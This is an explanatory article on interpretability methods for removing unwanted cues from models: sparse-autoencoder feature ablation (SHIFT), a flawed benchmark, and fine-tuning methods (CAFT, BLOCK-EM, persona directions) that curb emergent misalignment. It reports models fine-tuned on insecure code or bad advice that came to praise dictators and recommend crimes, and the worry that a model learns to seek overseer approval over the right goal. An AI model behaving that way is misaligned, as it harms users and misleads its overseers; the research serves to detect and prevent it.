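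The unwanted cue can also be spread over many features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) describes one cause, feature absorption. An SAE is trained to activate few features at a time, so if one concept always implies another, it may not activate the features for both. A "woman" feature might then not activate on the word "actress", because the "actress" feature already carries that information. Removing the "woman" feature would leave part of the gender cue in place. More of the cue can remain in the SAE's reconstruction error, which people can't interpret.

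People can also mislabel features. When Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to describe some of the Pythia features, the researchers often noticed the topic of the examples but missed the grammar. A feature for plural nouns could be labelled "text about politics". The features from the biography classifier were easier to understand, with an average interpretability rating of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for neurons from the same task. Features behind a subtler cue might not be as easy to understand.

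### Replacing the person

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the judge. For each feature, the model received five passages that activate the feature and five words that the feature promotes, and it scored how closely these related to gender or profession. Its agreement with human labels was moderate. After the researchers adjusted the prompt, Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect) was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. The model's most common error was labeling a related feature as unrelated.

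Better dictionaries also made removing spurious features simpler. The original experiment used many dictionaries across Pythia-70M. In the later comparison, that setup raised accuracy on profession from 59% to 88%, while a single TopK dictionary at one layer reached 90%.

In the 2024 study, the probes on Gemma relied mostly on profession, although Marks and colleagues' Gemma probe had relied mostly on gender. The researchers therefore had to test the method in reverse, by removing profession to improve the prediction of gender. They found that the batch size and learning rate affected which cue a probe picked up. When the data fit two rules equally well, these training settings can determine which one a classifier learns.

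### A benchmark that ranked a perfect dictionary too low

*SAEBench* turned the biography experiment into a standard test for dictionaries, called spurious correlation removal. The score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

For Marks and colleagues' Pythia classifier, this would be (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. The benchmark trains a second probe on gender labels and removes the features that matter most to that probe, without involving a person or a language-model judge. This is quick, but it uses labels for the unwanted cue, and SHIFT was designed to work without them.

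Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and specific features at the same time, scored best among more than 200 dictionaries. Most other designs did worse as they got larger. Karvonen and colleagues think larger dictionaries split a concept into more pieces, so removing a fixed number of features removes less of it.

The test turned out to be unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tried it on artificial activations whose true features were known. When the test removed ten features, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. When it removed 500, better dictionaries tended to score worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64. On real activations from Gemma, the score sometimes fell as a dictionary trained for longer. Chanin, who also worked on *SAEBench*, recommends against using the test.

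One possible reason is that the test removes a fixed number of features. If a perfect dictionary has one feature for the unwanted cue, the test removes that feature and nine others, some of which may be useful. A person using SHIFT could stop after the first. Chanin's results are therefore evidence against the benchmark and the rankings based on it, but they don't show that SHIFT fails.

### Removing directions during training

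SHIFT edits a classifier built on a frozen model. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), introduced by Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), applies a similar idea to fine-tuning the model itself. The researcher picks out directions for unwanted concepts and removes them from the activations during fine-tuning.

Ablating a feature during training can change what the model learns even if the data stay the same. In the biography example, the slope of the score with respect to w₂ is 3c. If c is held at 0 throughout training, the slope is 0 and w₂ never changes. Training then has to fit the labels through w₁, and if w₂ started at 0, the classifier would still ignore gender after the ablation stopped.

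The main test case has been emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code can make it praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. The examples fit both a narrow lesson, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "behave badly". According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold on the two models tested, which had 24 and 32 billion parameters. According to the same paper, CAFT needs dictionaries trained for each model and people to interpret their features.

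Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, automated the choice of features. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice until it became broadly misaligned. They compared its features with those of the original model, and kept 20 that could both cause misalignment in the original and reduce it in the misaligned copy. Then they fine-tuned the original model again with an extra penalty. For a feature that is more active in the misaligned model, the penalty is:

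penalty = max(0, current activation − original activation)²

The penalty is 0.09 if the activation rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and zero if it falls from 0.5 to 0.3. A constant λ sets the penalty's weight.

Penalising the same 20 features reduced misalignment by an average of 93% when models were trained on six other kinds of data, including bad legal advice and vulnerable code. The models still learned the narrow task almost as well, with a relative drop of 4.14%, but incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points. Penalising random features had no such benefit.

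But misalignment came back when training continued for more epochs, even under a strong penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the search and found new features in the same layer that could now produce it. Penalising both the original and new features kept misalignment lower. Longer training seems to have produced misalignment through features that were not penalised, so a result after one epoch may not last.

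Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found directions to remove without first needing a misaligned model. He ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and took the main differences in its activations. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning lowered misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions changed nothing. But removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. This is again the problem of mixed features, because recklessness is a large part of what a model learns from bad advice, and little is left to learn without it.

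With all three methods, researchers could see the misalignment by asking the fine-tuned models unrelated questions. The biography problem rules out this check, and *BLOCK-EM* cannot even choose its features without the evidence it provides.

### Collecting data or reading features

When someone knows the unwanted cue and can find counterexamples, collecting them is usually the better choice. Biographies of male nurses aren't hard to get, and they can correct and test the classifier. SHIFT takes much more setup. Marks and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for each part of Pythia-70M, on about 2 billion tokens each. Gemma already had dictionaries, so the remaining work was to read 46 features.

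Reading features makes most sense when nobody suspects a particular shortcut, since it is hard to collect counterexamples to an unknown one. It may be the only option when the labels can't separate an intended goal from an unintended one. Marks and colleagues worry about training advanced models on tasks that people can't judge well. "Do the right thing" and "do what the overseer approves of" would then earn the same rewards. More examples labeled by the same overseers would not separate the two goals, but a readable feature that represents the overseer's approval might.

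Data are the only option when no good dictionary exists or when the features mix the cues. They are also the only direct way to check whether a removal worked. Without the balanced biographies, Marks and colleagues could not have known whether their classifier had reached 93% accuracy or was still at 62%. But testing needs far fewer examples than training. If the true accuracy is around 90%, a random sample of 100 female professors and male nurses would measure it to within about six percentage points.
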